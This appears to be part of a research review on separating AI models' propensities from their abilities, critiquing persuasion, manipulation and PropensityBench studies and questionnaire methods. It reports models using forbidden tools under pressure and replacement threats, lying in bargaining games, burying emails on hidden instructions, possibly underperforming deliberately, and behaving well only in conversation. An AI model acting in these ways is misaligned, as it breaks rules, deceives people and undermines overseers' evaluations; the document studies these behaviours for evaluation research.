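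A single propensity can therefore look like two abilities, just as the cannon's angle looked like two quantities. Suppose four models that differ in a single propensity take task A, whose interval runs from −3 to 1, and task B, whose interval runs from −1 to 3. The formula with a = 1 gives these success rates.

| Model's propensity | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 54% | 4% |
| −1 | 100% | 54% |
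| 1 | 54% | 100% |
| 3 | 4% | 54% |

The two columns have zero correlation, although one propensity completely determines both. The scores also form a reversed association, since the second model scores higher than the first on both tasks but higher than the third only on A.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the formula on twelve LLMs and four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each propensity, easy enough that ability would rarely limit the score, and used GPT-4.1 to estimate the interval for every question. They then instructed the models to lean one way or the other, at seven levels. In most cases the estimated propensity had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed level, though for one model's introversion it was only 0.12.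 Llama 3.2 remained reluctant to answer questions beyond its knowledge even when its instructions encouraged it. According to the paper, the model may have resisted the prompt or been unable to follow it. Even these easy questions therefore did not fully separate propensity from ability.

In a second experiment, the researchers predicted which questions each model would get right. Each question was about a short passage, and half the questions had no answer in the passage. The first predictions used ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 abilities. Adding the interval for overreaching raised the average AUC from about 0.68 to 0.69. On six existing benchmarks, adding intervals for three propensities improved AUC by 0.019 for benchmarks excluded from the predictor's training, but by a statistically insignificant 0.0015 for those included in it.

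These gains are small, and they come from ratings of the questions rather than from the models' measured propensities. They suggest that the intervals contain information about the questions that the 18 ability ratings lack, but they do not show that a propensity measured with one test predicts a model's behaviour on another.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, including altruism and need for power, with 8,376 questions. Each question penalises an excess in only one direction, so no single question tests whether success peaks in the middle. The intervals are also rough. When an LLM rated the questions without seeing the intended intervals, it matched both ends exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level of both for 83.2%. The paper supplies materials for future studies but does not estimate the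 propensities of any AI system.

### Attempts and successes

To succeed at a task, a model usually has to attempt it and be able to do it:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Success at a task is evidence of both the tendency to attempt it and the ability to do it, but failure does not show which was missing. A model that cannot do a task has a success rate of zero however often it tries, so researchers who want to measure its tendency to try have to count attempts separately from successes. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* reports that Kowal and colleagues did this for persuasion in 2025 and found that models often try to persuade people on harmful topics that they would refuse to help with directly.

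That paper, by Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, also shows how much can go wrong when a score combines what a model can do with what it tends to do. They gave the same 15 models nine published tests of persuasion. Some tests called for honest argument, such as encouraging a simulated person to eat less meat, and others called for manipulation, such as playing a con artist who asks for donations. The same LLM played the listener in every test that needed one, so differences in listeners' resistance to persuasion could not affect the rankings. A refusal counted as zero.

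Eight of the nine tests were reliable, but they ranked the models quite differently. Their average rank correlation was 0.25, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.50 that allows for the choice of models. Correcting for noise raised the average only to 0.29. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised it to 0.34, with most of this increase coming from two models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both refused nearly every time they were asked to play the con artist, and Claude Fable 5.1 also refused every round of a game in which it had to trick the listener into saying a codeword.

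Models can also decline a request without refusing outright. In one test, models were told to write paragraphs of misleading evidence for a false claim, using 120 questions and 11 persuasion strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the claim instead of supporting it. The combined rate of both kinds of refusal ranged from 12% to 84% across models.

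When GPT-5.6 Sol's paragraphs supported the claim, they convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. But only 36% of its paragraphs supported the claim. If it never convinces anyone when it declines, its overall success rate would be about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A model that declined only 12% of the time and had the median success rate would score 55% (both overall rates were calculated for this report), so it would rank higher because it declined less often, even though its paragraphs were less persuasive.

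Models that declined more often scored lower, with a rank correlation of −0.81. More capable models declined more often, so the test ranked them low, and its average correlation with the other seven reliable tests was −0.26. When Dementaviciute and colleagues scored only the paragraphs that supported the claim, that average rose to +0.38. In the original score, differences in willingness had hidden an ability that the other tests also measure.

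Replacing −0.26 with 0.38 would raise the average correlation among all eight tests from 0.25 to about 0.41 (calculated for this report). Leaving out direct refusals in the other tests might bring it close to 0.5, not far below the 0.56 among the five tests of honest persuasion, which models rarely refuse. Differences in willingness may therefore explain much of the disagreement between tests, but even without refusals the tests would be far from interchangeable.

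Scoring only genuine attempts can inflate the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's 91% comes from the roughly one third of paragraphs in which it complied with the request, and the claims in those paragraphs may have been easier to defend. A fairer comparison would use only the combinations of question and strategy that every model attempted. GPT-4.1-mini both decided whether a paragraph supported the claim and played the listener, so the paragraphs it recognised as supportive may have been the ones most likely to convince it.

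Which way of scoring is right depends on the purpose. Counting refusals as zero measures how the released model behaves, which matters to someone deciding whether the public can use it safely. It is weak evidence of what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. Developers can measure that more directly by testing a version from before the final safety training. Models may also underperform deliberately, so even an apparently sincere attempt can understate their ability.

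### Whether capability predicts propensity

Safety scores can also reflect general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) found a close correlation between the two on many safety benchmarks, so developers can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety. Dementaviciute and colleagues took their check for this correlation from that paper.

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, report the opposite for a test of propensity. They conclude that general capability is "largely decoupled" from the propensity to act unsafely, because their propensity score has a correlation of about 0.10 with a model's rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

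The correlation is based on 12 models from only five developers. With so few models, its 95% interval runs from −0.50 to 0.64 (calculated for this report), so more capable models might be considerably more or considerably less likely to act unsafely. The direction of the estimate is also unclear, because the figure's caption describes a positive correlation between capability and unsafe behaviour, while the text describes one between capability and safety.

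The data do support the more modest claim that capability and this propensity score are not close to interchangeable. If the models are treated as independent, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.57 (calculated for this report), well below 0.9. The two could still be related.

The propensity measured is also narrower than its name suggests. Each of the 5,874 tasks gives an agent two tools that are supposed to achieve the same result. One is safe, while the instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would do. The safe tool always returns an error that attributes the failure to the system behind the tool, so the agent has no reason to keep correcting its own request. The agent then receives up to 12 messages that increase the pressure on it, for example with a deadline or a threat to replace it. Its propensity score is the share of tasks in which it uses the forbidden tool at least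 once.

Using the forbidden tool is the only way to finish the task. The score therefore measures how often a model breaks a rule after the safe tool has failed, rather than which of two working tools it prefers. This is useful to know because real tools fail and real managers apply pressure. But a model could score badly and still choose the safe tool whenever it works. Varying how often the safe tool fails would show how much of the score depends on having no alternative.

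Ability may still affect the score, although Sehwag and colleagues designed the tasks to exclude it. To use the safe tool, an agent often has to collect information from other tools first, whereas the forbidden tool needs no input. A weak model might use the forbidden tool because it can't operate the safe one. The two smallest models, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, had the highest scores before any pressure, at 57.8% and 37.6%, though Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost as high as Llama, at 37.1%. The benchmark also measures how competently models use its tools, so researchers could repeat the comparison among models that use them equally well.

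### One propensity or many

The tasks cover four fields: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and self-proliferation, in which an AI system copies or spreads itself. Sehwag and colleagues call safety weaknesses "highly domain-specific", since the average score ranges from 34.1% in biology to 55.5% in cybersecurity. But this is a difference in level, because the 12 models rank in almost the same order in all four fields, with rank correlations from 0.88 to 0.99 (calculated for this report).

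The models' order also stayed much the same when the forbidden tool was given a harmless-sounding name, although the scores changed a lot. With the warnings unchanged, the average score rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, and o4-mini's rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. The rankings with the two kinds of name correlate at 0.93 (calculated for this report).

Every task has the same structure, with a safe tool that fails and increasingly urgent messages. The agreement across tasks could therefore be a method effect, even though it looks like a single propensity to break rules under pressure. Checking this requires measuring the propensity in several different ways.

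Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, did this for manipulation, with six models. The models could manipulate others in five environments:

- bargaining over tokens while hiding what the tokens are worth to them;
- arguing the false side of a debate;
- keeping tokens that a village needs for a common fund;
- answering a buyer's questions about a faulty product;
- rating candidates on a committee while secretly favouring one of them.

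Zaman and colleagues ranked the models in each environment by their scores when the instructions permitted manipulation. Across the ten pairs of environments, the average rank correlation was 0.055. Four of the correlations were negative, and none was above 0.55. They conclude that manipulation is not a stable trait of a model.

Six models are too few to establish that. If the five environments are treated as five judges of the same models, the 95% interval for their average correlation is about −0.14 to 0.59 (calculated for this report). This rules out close agreement between the environments, but not a moderately stable propensity.

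The scores also measure different things. The debate score depends on how far the jurors changed their minds, so it reflects skill in arguing as well as willingness to mislead. Some of the disagreement between environments may therefore again come from mixing ability with propensity. Counting misleading statements in the debates, whether or not they persuaded the jurors, would make that score more comparable to the others.

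Models with similar averages can also respond differently to circumstances. In the bargaining game, Llama 3.3 70B lied in 9.5% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 11.9%. But when a penalty made lying unprofitable, Claude and the other four reasoning models almost stopped lying, while Llama barely changed. Zaman and colleagues suggest that Llama was not weighing the costs and benefits of lying at all.

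The pattern of which conditions mattered did carry over to a new environment. In the first five environments, permission and incentives had the largest effects when manipulation involved an action or a commitment, such as keeping tokens from the fund. Task difficulty had the largest effect when manipulation involved misrepresenting facts. Before running a sixth environment, in which an agent had a hidden instruction to bury certain emails, the researchers predicted that permission would matter more than difficulty. Its effect was about six times as large on average. This supports a theory about the environments, but it doesn't show that any model has a stable level of manipulativeness.

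The two studies suggest opposite conclusions, and their formats may explain why. A ranking of models from *PropensityBench* carries over well to other subjects in the same format. Neither study shows that a ranking carries over to a different format, as it must for an evaluator to predict behaviour outside the test.

### Asking models about themselves

The easiest way to measure a propensity is with a questionnaire. One benchmark puts the model in the role of a babysitter and has it choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. Choosing the first option shows that the model can identify the right answer, which is closer to an ability than to a propensity.

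Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that a model's answers to moral questionnaires predict what the same model would do as an agent. A questionnaire gives a short description that highlights the moral issue, and it usually offers a few fixed options and ends after one answer. An agent may have to notice the issue among emails, files and messages. It also composes its own actions over many steps, with software around it that supplies memory and prompts it to plan.

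They call their evidence preliminary, and much of it concerns levels. For example, they cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models acting as agents often carry out harmful requests that they would refuse in conversation. This shows that refusals in conversation overstate how safe an agent will be, but not whether the models that refuse most in conversation are also the safest agents.

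MacDiarmid and colleagues found that standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not in agentic tasks. This is some evidence that the two tendencies are distinct, but it is a single dissociation within one model, and behavior in conversation may just be easier to fix. Still, a developer who had tested only conversations would have thought the training had worked.

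In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, and the models said no in more than 99% of cases. Under pressure, the same models used it in 10.5% to 79.0% of tasks. Their answers were nearly all the same, so the answers could not predict which models would break the rule. But the question was about what the rule said, and asking the models what they would do under pressure might have produced more varied answers.

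Questionnaires can also give conflicting results, as Contreras's two question formats did. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities, that evaluations of AI systems' values can vary greatly with simple design choices. If two questionnaires about the same tendency give conflicting results, at least one is a poor guide to behaviour.

A questionnaire could still be useful if it ranked models in the same order as their behaviour does. To test this, researchers would have to ask models what they would do in various situations, then put the same models into those situations as agents, with realistic tools and distractions.
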